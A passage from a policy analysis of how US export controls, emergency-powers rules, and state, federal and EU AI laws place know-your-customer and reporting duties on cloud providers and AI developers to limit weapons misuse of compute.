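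The president also may not use IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of informational materials such as publications, films and artworks, in any format. In 2020 federal courts in Washington and Philadelphia blocked Commerce Department orders that would have barred American companies from providing hosting and other services to the video app TikTok. The judges found that the orders probably regulated informational materials indirectly. A special measure that took thousands of foreign websites offline would be open to the same challenge. The training report is legally safer because it forbids nothing and concerns the rental of processors. No court has settled whether model weights are informational materials, so a developer could still argue that they are and that the report burdens their export.

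Another difficulty is that the training report would include payment details and a log of internet addresses, and the Stored Communications Act limits the disclosure of such customer records. A court would have to decide whether IEEPA's power to require reports overrides those limits. IEEPA does not mention that act, which Congress passed nine years later.

### The Supreme Court's tariff ruling

In February 2026 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA doesn't authorize tariffs. IEEPA lets the president "regulate" imports, but a tariff is a tax, and the Court found no other statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax.

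That reasoning hardly affects the cloud rule, which raises no revenue. The majority said IEEPA's verbs cover actions such as sanctioning foreign actors or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". Requiring an American company to identify its foreign customers fits that description well. The Court also declined to fully define the limits of the power to regulate imports.

Part of Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion could help a challenger more. He applied the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it delegates a power of great economic or political importance. He rejected an exception for emergency laws, and one of his reasons for ruling against the tariffs was that no president had used IEEPA to impose them before. A cloud provider could similarly argue that no president has used IEEPA to impose identity checks on a whole industry.

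But only two other justices joined that part of the opinion, so it isn't binding. The cloud rule would also involve far less money. BIS expected it to cost industry at most $171.7 million a year, while the government had cited projections that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion. And sanctions rules under IEEPA already require companies to report the property they freeze. The identity checks and training reports are therefore probably about as lawful as they were before the ruling. A special measure against a large country would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge, because it could cut off far more trade.

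### What commenters said

BIS had asked for comments in September 2021, before it drafted the rule, and received 21. Many commenters supported keeping records on customers, and most worried about the cost. BIS accepted several of their suggestions. It let providers design their own checks according to risk, and it excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American providers, because commenters argued that including them would go beyond the 2021 order. It also offered an exemption from the identity checks to providers with an approved program for detecting and preventing abuse, but they would still have to file training reports.

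Some commenters argued that the checks wouldn't work because capable hackers know how to get around them. BIS responded mostly with procedural requirements, such as making providers keep verifying their customers' information and plan what to do when a check failed. The objection is strongest for small accounts, where a stolen passport and a prepaid card might be enough, and much weaker for a $216 million contract, which a provider's lawyers and sales staff would examine closely. The rule would therefore be best at identifying large customers, who are the least likely to be lone attackers.

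Others feared that foreign customers would move to foreign providers. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, their response to the 2024 text, Feldgoise and Dohmen of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, supported the identity checks despite their limits. But they recommended that BIS hold back the AI provisions until it had persuaded allied governments to adopt matching rules. Their advice makes sense for large training runs, since a company able to spend hundreds of millions of dollars can choose where to spend it. The exclusion of foreign subsidiaries also makes the rules easier to avoid, because a customer might only have to sign with an American provider's subsidiary in another country, unless that subsidiary was reselling its parent's service.

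The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, was more critical. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), it agreed with the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds, but argued that flaws in the proposed solutions would make them ineffective.

On privacy, some of the 2021 commenters wanted the rule to be consistent with European and Californian data protection law, while many others wanted it to give the police easier access to the records of companies that register web addresses. BIS responded that the information it wanted was either unprotected or fell within an exemption. It proposed limiting which employees could see the records, and asked whether providers should have to delete data on customers who turned out to be American. These steps would reduce the risk of leaks, but they wouldn't help foreign journalists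 or dissidents who use American servers because they can do so anonymously, and who would have to trust both the provider and the US government with their names.

### Where the rule stands

BIS stopped taking comments on April 29, 2024, and AGORA lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. In January 2025, Trump revoked the 2023 AI order, removing the instruction to require training reports and reseller checks. He left his own 2021 order in place, and the proposed regulation cites that order among its legal authorities but not the AI order. BIS could therefore finalize the identity checks without a new instruction from the president. The training report would need a new order or a looser reading of the 2021 order, which doesn't mention AI training.

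Neither seems to be a priority. MLex's *US Commerce hints at copper inclusions process, AI export control plan* (2026) reports that BIS's July 2026 submission to the government's regulatory agenda highlighted copper tariffs, AI export controls and drones. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* lists the same three as the bureau's most important planned actions for the 2026 fiscal year. The list covers only major actions, so the omission of the cloud rule doesn't mean BIS has withdrawn it. But BIS has since turned to export law to control foreign use of American chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the bureau's November 2026 rule on remote access as "sweeping".

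## Export controls on weapons uses and on remote access to AI chips

The United States restricted exports that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction long before anyone proposed reporting duties for compute. Those controls can apply to any customer abroad and any size of order, but only if the seller knows about the weapon. The remote access rule of November 2026 requires a licence when data centres outside the United States supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other embargoed countries, even if the work is harmless.

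### Controls on weapons uses

The weapons controls are in part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations. According to BIS's *§ 744.1 General provisions*, section 744.2 covers nuclear activities, section 744.3 missiles, and section 744.4 chemical and biological weapons. No section deals specifically with radiological weapons. The nuclear and missile controls are more lenient for some countries, while section 744.4 applies worldwide and, BIS says, covers the "design, development, production, stockpiling, or use" of chemical or biological weapons.

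That list of verbs resembles the CBRN clause in the 2023 AI order, but section 744.4 applies even if the item doesn't help "substantially", and regardless of the user's expertise. An exporter who knows that one ordinary server will help someone design a biological weapon needs a licence, whether the buyer is a government laboratory or a beginner working at home. BIS can also notify a company that a particular shipment or customer requires a licence because the risk is unacceptable, and the company can't then argue that it didn't know.

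The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) directs the president to control what "U.S. persons" do in connection with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, as well as what they export, as BIS explained when it added that instruction to its regulations. Section 744.6 requires U.S. persons to have a licence to "support" such a weapon, which includes performing any contract or service that they know may assist it. "May assist" is an easier test to meet than "will be used", the test in section 744.4.

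A cloud provider could therefore violate section 744.6 without exporting anything. If an American provider learned that a customer in another country was using its servers to design a biological weapon, it would have to stop serving that customer or apply for a licence, which BIS would almost certainly refuse. The rule applies however few chips the customer uses. The law is less clear if the customer is also American. Section 744.4 wouldn't apply, because a sale within the United States isn't an export. Section 744.6 covers support for chemical and biological weapons anywhere in the world, but a court might hesitate to apply an export regulation to a purely domestic service.

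### Companies must ask, but they needn't report

These controls give companies a strong reason to question their customers, because deliberately avoiding the facts can count as knowing them and export penalties are heavy. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for shipping chip-making equipment to a blacklisted company in China without a licence. The equipment was worth about $126 million, and BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) notes that the law allowed a penalty of at most twice that value.

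But a company doesn't have to tell BIS what it learns. Suppose a supplier asks what a machine is for, gets an evasive answer and cancels the order. The supplier has complied with the law, BIS may never hear about the customer, and the customer can try another supplier. By contrast, a bank that refuses a suspicious transaction usually still has to report it.

Companies often report their own violations because BIS treats those that come forward more leniently. The German manufacturer Bosch did so before agreeing in June 2026 to pay $36 million over shipments to the Chinese technology company Huawei. These reports reach BIS after the goods have shipped and mostly concern the seller's mistakes.

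The knowledge test is also harder to apply to cloud services than to goods. A supplier of laboratory equipment can ask why a customer with no laboratory wants it, but most orders for access to chips look alike to a cloud provider. The ban on deliberate blindness doesn't require a provider to search every customer's files when nothing seems wrong. The rule also gives providers some reason not to search more than it requires, because they might find something that forces them to drop a paying customer.

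### Why renting computing power wasn't an export

In 2009 advice quoted by WilmerHale, BIS said that renting out computing power is not an export because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". When a researcher in Jakarta rents a server in Virginia, data and results travel back and forth, but the server stays in Virginia. The advice did not affect section 744.6, under which a service can count as support for a weapon even if it isn't an export.

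The advice became much more important after October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the chips could still rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of the largest importers of American AI chips, while data centres there sold computing power to China. An October 2023 rule required a licence for chips sent to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it didn't specify whether chips were "for" a company that only rented time on them.

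### The AI Diffusion Rule and the statement of May 2025

In January 2025, BIS tried a much broader approach. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended licensing to advanced chips going anywhere in the world. The rule made exceptions for 18 allies and partners, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), and would have set national caps for many other countries. Data centre operators could get a general authorization if they accepted conditions that included reporting to BIS.

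The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced "closed" models, whose developers keep the weights private. This requirement was arguably more relevant to weapons than the chip controls, because anyone who obtains a dangerous model's weights can run it with far less computing power than it took to train. But BIS left out models with public weights, which a non-expert could get most easily.

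Companies were supposed to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would repeal the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports. BIS (2025) published a policy statement on training AI models the same day as the announcement, presenting it as an update to its earlier advice.

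The statement warns that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable weapons of mass destruction or help military intelligence in Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5. D:5 is the group of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS listed three activities that may require a licence:

- supplying advanced chips to anyone, such as a foreign cloud provider, who will use them to train models for a company with its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau
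- changing the use or user of chips that a cloud provider already has, so that they train models for such a company
- providing support or performing any service, as a U.S. person, that may assist such training

In each case, the test is met only if the supplier knows both who the training is for and that somebody will use the model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Read literally, this test is hard to meet because a supplier will rarely have evidence of a model's eventual use. Mondaq interprets the statement to mean that the training itself is a red flag. On that reading, a supplier that learns it is helping to train a model for a Chinese company must ask about weapons uses before it continues.

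The third activity can include an American cloud provider's ordinary service, even if the chips never leave the United States. The statement sets no minimum amount of compute, so it could apply to a small biological model as well as a large chatbot. It doesn't mention running a finished model, and it covers only work for companies from the embargoed countries and Macau. Sections 744.4 and 744.6 still apply elsewhere, so an American provider that knowingly helped a terrorist group in Europe would need a licence.

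BIS also threatened to put foreign companies on its Entity List, an export blacklist, for training models that could support these uses, even if the companies had broken no American rule. Losing the supply of American chips could hurt a foreign data centre that relies on them more than a fine would.

The red flags that BIS published with the statement include a customer that bought no advanced chips before the 2022 restrictions, and a data centre that can't show it has enough power and cooling to run the chips it ordered. According to National Law Review, the guidance paid particular attention to data centres of more than 10 megawatts. These signs might help a chip seller notice smuggling, but they wouldn't help a cloud provider recognize dangerous work on a pathogen.

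### The remote access rule of November 2026

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim final rule, on November 16, 2026. It took effect on November 19, when BIS published it in the Federal Register, so companies have to comply while BIS takes comments. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. The rule replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its text.

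The main new provision, section 744.24, requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, if the company knows they are going to a data centre that serves companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule, as quoted by National Law Review, applies if the data centre "is providing or will provide access to more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'" to those customers. TPP stands for total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed.

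American export rules still apply to controlled chips after they go abroad, and they cover many chips made in other countries with American technology. This lets BIS regulate data centres that have never dealt directly with an American company. Suppose a Malaysian data centre lawfully imported 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2024 for local customers, and a Chinese company now wants to rent 1,000 of them. Even though the chips would not move, BIS would treat the new use as a "transfer (in-country)" that requires a licence. The operator would need the licence even if somebody else had imported the chips (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing*, 2026).

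The rule also covers some indirect customers. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the preamble includes data centres whose customers are from unrestricted countries but train models for a restricted company, help to train them, or provide models to it. This goes further than the May 2025 statement, which covered only training. An operator might therefore have to find out who its customers are and who buys AI services from them.

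Section 744.24 doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because their chips haven't been exported. Under this section, a Chinese company could rent 1,000 chips in Virginia without the licence required to rent them in Malaysia. The 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers would have made the Virginia provider verify the company's identity, but BIS never finalised it. Section 744.6 would still forbid the American provider from knowingly supporting a weapon.

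### What 12 million means in chips

A chip's TPP is its maximum number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and National Law Review gives its exact TPP as 15,832. A customer therefore crosses the 12 million threshold with 758 H100s. With Nvidia's newer chips, National Law Review calculates that 334 B200s or five racks of the GB200 system would be enough.

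WilmerHale calls this threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a company export up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year to each recipient without a licence. The 2023 AI order's reporting threshold for clusters was about 130 times higher than the new one. At roughly 10 kilowatts per eight-H100 server, 758 H100s need about one megawatt, a tenth of the size of the data centres that BIS singled out in 2025.

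The TPP threshold is high for biological models, though. At the useful speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations but less than four days to reach 10^23, the 2023 order's biological threshold. TPP measures speed, and section 744.24 doesn't limit how long a customer can use the chips. A restricted company could therefore rent 750 of them for a year and complete about 9 × 10^24 operations, roughly 90 times the biological threshold, without anyone needing a licence under this section.

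BIS counts the computing power supplied at one site or across "linked data centers", so a company can't avoid the rule simply by dividing its work between buildings. Linked data centers share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. The link can be digital, so the sites could be in different countries. But the definition seems to leave out data centres with no such connection, so a company that rented 500 chips from each of two unrelated providers might stay under the threshold at both.

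It's also unclear whether an operator has to add together the chips it rents to different restricted customers. Suppose a data centre rents 500 H100s to one Chinese company and 300 to another. Neither customer exceeds the threshold alone, but together they do. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds no clear answer in the rule and advises companies to document how they calculate the total.

### When a data centre won't answer

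Under section 744.24, the most serious red flag is a foreign data centre that can't or won't give enough information about its customers. In that case, BIS presumes that the seller knows the chips are for a restricted use, and the seller needs a licence unless it can resolve the doubt first.

This amounts to a know-your-customer (KYC) duty that works through the supply chain. The supplier must find out how the data centre screens its customers, including whether it checks for "direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in Macau or the D:5 countries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) calls these checks "layered", because the supplier has to question a data centre about customers it may never meet. Even if no licence is needed at the time of sale, the supplier must warn the data centre that later changes in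 its customers could require one.

The ownership checks go further than the licence requirement. If a company in Norway has one Chinese investor with a 10% stake, the data centre's checks should identify that investor. But the stake alone probably wouldn't trigger the licence requirement, because the company's headquarters and ultimate parent would still be outside the restricted countries. BIS wants the wider checks because a Chinese company might otherwise restructure or spin off a foreign business to avoid the rule.

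Under these rules, the seller must keep the customer information and be able to produce it, but doesn't have to send it to BIS routinely. BIS sees it when someone applies for a licence or when BIS asks for it.

Operators that already serve restricted companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Applying by then isn't enough. The deadline applies to operators supplying a "significant" volume of computing power. The rule doesn't define "significant", but WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million threshold. BIS will review applications case by case, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

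### What companies must report

The rule creates two reporting duties, both conditions for avoiding a licence. One comes with a new licence requirement for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to restricted users. In these countries, a recipient doesn't need the licence if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. Chips going to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except in deals that involve only preapproved organizations, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

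Each report is due by the first business day of the following month. According to National Law Review, it must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any other end users, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. BIS would learn, for instance, that an American cloud company had received 5,000 chips in Singapore, but the required details don't include what anyone trains on them.

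The other duty concerns recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to suggest products or posts. A data centre can supply any amount of computing power to a restricted company without a licence under section 744.24 if the company uses it only for a commercial recommender system and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must not also generate new content. Businesses such as ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, might benefit.

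This report describes what a customer uses compute for, which American rules rarely require, but it covers only customers whose work BIS has already decided is acceptable. A supplier has a strong reason to file it, because filing means it doesn't need a licence. Reporting suspected weapons work would instead hurt the supplier, which would probably lose the customer. The recommender exception also depends on the operator knowing what its customer is running, but a chatbot and a recommender can use the same chips, so the operator may have to rely on the customer's word.

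The November rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers, its special authorization for data centres and its control on model weights. BIS kept the worldwide rule that covers chips made abroad with American technology, as well as an exception for manufacturing. Developers therefore no longer face a specific licence requirement for exporting the weights of their most advanced models. Section 744.4 could still stop a developer from sending unpublished weights to someone it knows will use them for a biological weapon.

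### Does ECRA allow the rule?

BIS bases its export rules on ECRA, which is permanent. The emergency powers behind the 2024 cloud proposal need a yearly declaration, and the industrial survey authority behind the quarterly reports needs regular renewal by Congress. But ECRA mainly authorizes controls on exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of *items*, and computing power isn't obviously an item.

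BIS's best argument is that it regulates the chip rather than the rental. ECRA defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. When a data centre in Malaysia starts training models for a Chinese company, its chips arguably have a new use and a new user, even though they haven't moved. BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

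The main argument against it is that BIS advised for years that providing computing power was outside its regulations. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend ECRA to remote access through cloud services. The House passed the bill by 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it has not become law. WilmerHale infers from BIS's support that BIS thought it needed the bill. The inference isn't conclusive, because agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have. Still, a company challenging the rule would certainly quote that support in court, and after *Loper Bright* judges needn't defer to BIS's reading of ECRA.

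The 90-day deadline seems especially hard to justify. If a data centre has served the same Chinese company since 2024 and continues to do so, neither the use nor the user has changed, so it's unclear what "transfer" would need a licence. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition these licences would exempt the operator from. But BIS may not need to win that argument, because it can threaten to cut off an operator's future chip supply.

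BIS also holds that some rentals were already illegal. It reads the October 2023 rule as requiring a licence whenever a restricted company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. National Law Review is sceptical about applying this reading to past deals. A company that relied on BIS's older advice could argue that it had no fair notice of the new reading, which would be a good defence against a fine even if a court upheld the rule for the future.

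The rule would be hard to challenge, because Congress exempted BIS's work under ECRA from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies usually rely on to challenge regulations. A company might instead have to show that BIS had clearly exceeded its powers, or wait to challenge the rule until BIS tried to punish it. Many data centre operators will probably comply without waiting for a court ruling, since they need to keep buying chips.

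The legal basis for section 744.6 is much firmer. ECRA expressly mentions U.S. persons' activities connected with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so BIS can regulate an American provider's support for such activities without treating a cloud service as a transfer of chips. ECRA also lets BIS demand records and information from the companies it regulates. BIS has not proposed requiring American providers to report foreign customers they dropped because of suspected weapons work. It probably could, though the Stored Communications Act might limit what the reports could include.

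### Why the rule would miss a lone non-expert

The 2026 rule targets China and similar states, not lone non-experts. Its stated purpose is to stop restricted companies from using foreign data centres to get round the limits on chip sales. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) likewise describes the main target as companies in China and other restricted countries that rent large amounts of computing power.

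Section 744.24 applies according to where a company has its headquarters and how much computing power it can use, regardless of whether its work involves weapons. If a Chinese supermarket chain rented 1,000 H100s in Thailand to forecast demand for vegetables, its provider would need a licence. A Swiss company renting the same chips to design toxins would not trigger the section. Nor would a beginner running a public model on a single chip, whether American or Chinese, because the section covers companies and starts at about 758 chips.

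The rule probably wouldn't have covered the scientists in Anthropic's biological cases either. If the intermediary platform in the grant application case had used a foreign data centre instead of US infrastructure, the rule might have covered it for providing models to a restricted company, but only if the computing power was above the threshold.

Sections 744.4 and 744.6 are better suited to a lone non-expert abroad, because they cover a single server and don't require a link to a particular government. But they depend on the provider discovering the plan. If an intelligence agency or a foreign police force had already identified the customer, BIS could use its power to notify companies to tell the provider that serving that person required a licence, and the provider would have to stop.

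## Bills and laws that put the duty on cloud providers or on AI developers

The quarterly reports, the foreign-customer checks and the remote access rule all depend on laws that Congress wrote mainly for other purposes. A legislature can avoid that problem by writing the duty into a new statute. Two 2024 bills, one in California and one in the US Senate, would have done this for cloud providers, but neither became law. The laws that did pass, in California, New York and the European Union, put duties on the companies that develop AI models.

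### California's duty on cluster operators

In August 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Most of the bill concerned developers, but one section put duties on anyone operating a "computing cluster", defined by the same network and computing speeds as in the 2023 executive order. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an earlier version of these duties as "know your customer" requirements in its analysis of the bill.

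The duty applied when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model". Until 2027, that meant a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, or a very expensive adaptation of such a model. The operator had to establish the customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment, including any card number or cryptocurrency wallet. It also had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and log the IP addresses the customer used to manage the machines. The operator had to repeat the checks each time the customer used that much compute.

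These checks covered American customers as well as foreign ones, because California didn't have to justify its rule with a foreign threat. The operator had to keep records for seven years and give them to the state attorney general "upon request", but it had no duty to send routine reports. SB 1047 did not apply where it conflicted with federal law, so the attorney general would probably have needed at least a subpoena under the Stored Communications Act to get customers' details.

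Operators also had to be able to promptly shut down any resources a customer was using to train or run models. The section didn't specify when they should use this power or let officials order a shutdown, though the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. The fine was at most $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. The maximum first fine was less than 0.05% of the value of a rental contract worth more than $100 million.

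The bill covered weapons through its definition of "critical harm", which listed first the creation or use of a CBRN weapon "in a manner that results in mass casualties". Only developers had to assess whether a model could cause such harm. A cluster operator had to record the customer's purpose but not judge whether it was dangerous, so "drug discovery" would have been an acceptable answer.

The digital rights group EFF (2024) raised privacy concerns about an earlier draft, which also required operators to collect personal information and keep records for seven years. The final text partly addressed these concerns by letting operators accept a company's general contact details instead of an employee's name.

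Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on stronger evidence. He did not object specifically to the bill's customer checks.

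His point about small models applies especially well to biology. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations in the definition, but not the $100 million minimum, which was set by statute. At the chip price assumed earlier, 10^23 operations cost about $210,000, so lowering the operations threshold would not have covered a typical biological AI model. The minimum would also have exempted more large models as compute became cheaper. If prices fell by slightly more than half, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million.

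### The Senate bill of December 2024

In December 2024, U.S. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have created duties for chip sellers, cloud providers, data centre owners and developers. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, describes the bill as the first to deal exclusively with extreme national security risks from AI, meaning CBRN and cyber threats.

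Chip sellers and cloud providers would have had to follow know-your-customer standards when dealing with foreign persons. They would have collected each customer's name, internet address and beneficial owners, and the place where the customer would use the product. The standards would also have had to cover "identifying and reporting on" potential customers or transactions that could pose national security risks.

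The bill comes closer than any rule discussed so far to making cloud providers report customers who might be working on a weapon. It set no minimum amount of compute for these checks, and it covered risks other than hacking. Merapi Labs, the fictional Singapore company whose $630,000 protein model fell outside the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, could have been reported if its provider thought the work was a security risk. The reporting provision didn't cover American customers or foreigners living in the United States.

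The bill left the meaning of "national security risks" to a new office, so it's hard to tell how many reports providers would have filed. A provider that broke the rules could have been fined up to $1 million a day, which would probably have led to the defensive over-reporting that Cato complains of in banking. The bill also had no express exception to the Stored Communications Act. A court might have inferred one because Congress would have required the reports, but a sentence in the bill would have settled the question.

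The bill would have required the owner of a data centre capable of 10^20 operations per second to report only the centre's location and the owner's name. Developers would have had much heavier duties. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or designed to produce outputs about biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. Specialized models also had to exceed 10^26 operations, so mentioning biology made little practical difference. The Secretary of Commerce would have recommended any changes to this definition at least every two years, based on what models could do.

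Unlike the 2023 order, the bill gave officials a way to measure uplift. They would have had to establish a "baseline risk", meaning a person's ability to create a CBRN or cyber threat without one of these models, and design a test of whether a model increased it. Developers would have run the test before releasing a model. But the bill didn't specify whether the person in the baseline was a beginner or a trained virologist, and a model could greatly help a beginner while hardly helping a virologist.

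Developers would have sent the results to an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill authorized $50 million for the office and required its staff to include experts in biotechnology and physics. The office would have had 90 days to review a model and could have banned its release if the developer hadn't done enough to reduce CBRN or cyber risks. Anyone who knowingly released a banned model would have faced up to ten years in prison.

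That goes well beyond a reporting duty, but the bill didn't expressly require developers to wait for the review to finish, and it left timelines to later regulations. Waiting would have been essential for a model with public weights, because copies that people have already downloaded can't be recalled by a ban. The bill expired when that Congress ended, about two weeks after the senators introduced it.

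### The laws that apply to developers

California's second attempt, *SB 53*, became law in September 2025. It kept SB 1047's plan for a public computing cluster but dropped the customer checks. New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has a lower compute threshold than either state law.

| | Trigger | Main reports | Maximum penalty |
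|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Training with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for developers earning over $500 million a year | Public safety framework and model reports; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Training with more than 10^26 operations, for large developers | Public safety protocol; incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
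| EU AI Act | Training with more than 10^25 operations | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks; reports of serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish how it assesses and reduces "catastrophic risk". One such risk is a model giving "expert-level assistance" to somebody creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, in an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. "Expert-level" describes the help rather than the person receiving it, so a model that taught a beginner basic laboratory skills might fall outside the definition, even if those were the skills the beginner lacked.

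The incident reporting rules have a larger gap. For weapons, SB 53 generally counts an event as a "critical safety incident" only after a catastrophic risk has caused harm. A company that catches a user trying to design a toxin and closes the account usually doesn't have to report it. Anthropic published its five biological cases voluntarily. SB 1047 would have covered more, because it would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm, including certain unauthorized uses of a model.

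The public reports under California's SB 53 are more useful. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard biosecurity report, describes the document that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic judged that the models could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them. That finding is very close to the 2023 order's CBRN clause, and a cloud provider couldn't have learned it from billing records. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish summaries of such assessments, though they choose the tests themselves.

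New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to keep detailed test results and to guard against unreasonable risks, including the creation or use of CBRN weapons. The version the legislature passed covered some models made by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation can transfer abilities using far less compute than the original training, so a rule based only on the number of training operations can easily fail to cover the new model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law and reduced the penalties. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

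The European notice is the closest of the three to a true compute report. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 operations or learning that it will. At the price assumed earlier, that much compute costs about $21 million. The EU AI Act presumes that a model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", although the developer can argue otherwise. The Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based, and the Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026.

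A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can meet the Act's safety duties. Developers that sign its safety chapter must always assess the risks of CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The CBRN category includes models that make it much easier for malicious people to develop, obtain or use a weapon, and models that would make an attack much worse, so it covers help for experts as well as beginners. Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report with its risk assessment and test results. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, while Meta refused.

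These rules don't work well for small biological models. The Belfer Center notes that the EU AI Act has no separate category for them, though regulators might treat some as general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines make that less likely, because they describe general-purpose models as able to generate language, images or video. A person who strips the safeguards from a public model is also unlikely to count as its developer, because under the guidelines the modification generally has to use at least a third of the original training compute. The Commission's proposed Biotech Act could help close the gap for biological models by setting up an advisory group to monitor them and alert EU institutions to any that seemed to pose a "biological systemic risk".

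### The federal government's voluntary approach

Congress has passed no law setting safety requirements for AI models. Under President Trump's June 2026 order, developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. The Belfer Center points out that the review covers only cybersecurity, so a developer can take part without telling officials anything about biological weapons.

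Officials have been slow to publish the testing standards. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House had shared a draft with leading AI companies by late July but hadn't published it. It also cites a Bloomberg report that the administration was considering an independent regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry body that oversees American stockbrokers. *Tech Bills of the Week* (Nextgov, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in August, and that Senator Mark Warner and other Democrats had written to the administration asking for information about it. Until officials publish the standards, outsiders can't tell what a model has to do to pass.

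The September accord covers more subjects, including biosecurity and chemical threats. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Under the accord, in addition to the monitoring and outside audits described earlier, each company should have an internal team check its controls and an independent board committee oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

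Under the accord, reports about dangerous capabilities go to a company's own board, and the company has no duty to pass them to the government. The accord's controls apply to models, not to people who rent chips. Microsoft and Amazon, which run two of the largest clouds, didn't sign. According to Crowell & Moring, the accord suggests only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law. The firm adds that regular standard-setting meetings between competitors could raise antitrust concerns, which Egan and Heim also expected when cloud providers share information about customers.

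### Proposals in Congress

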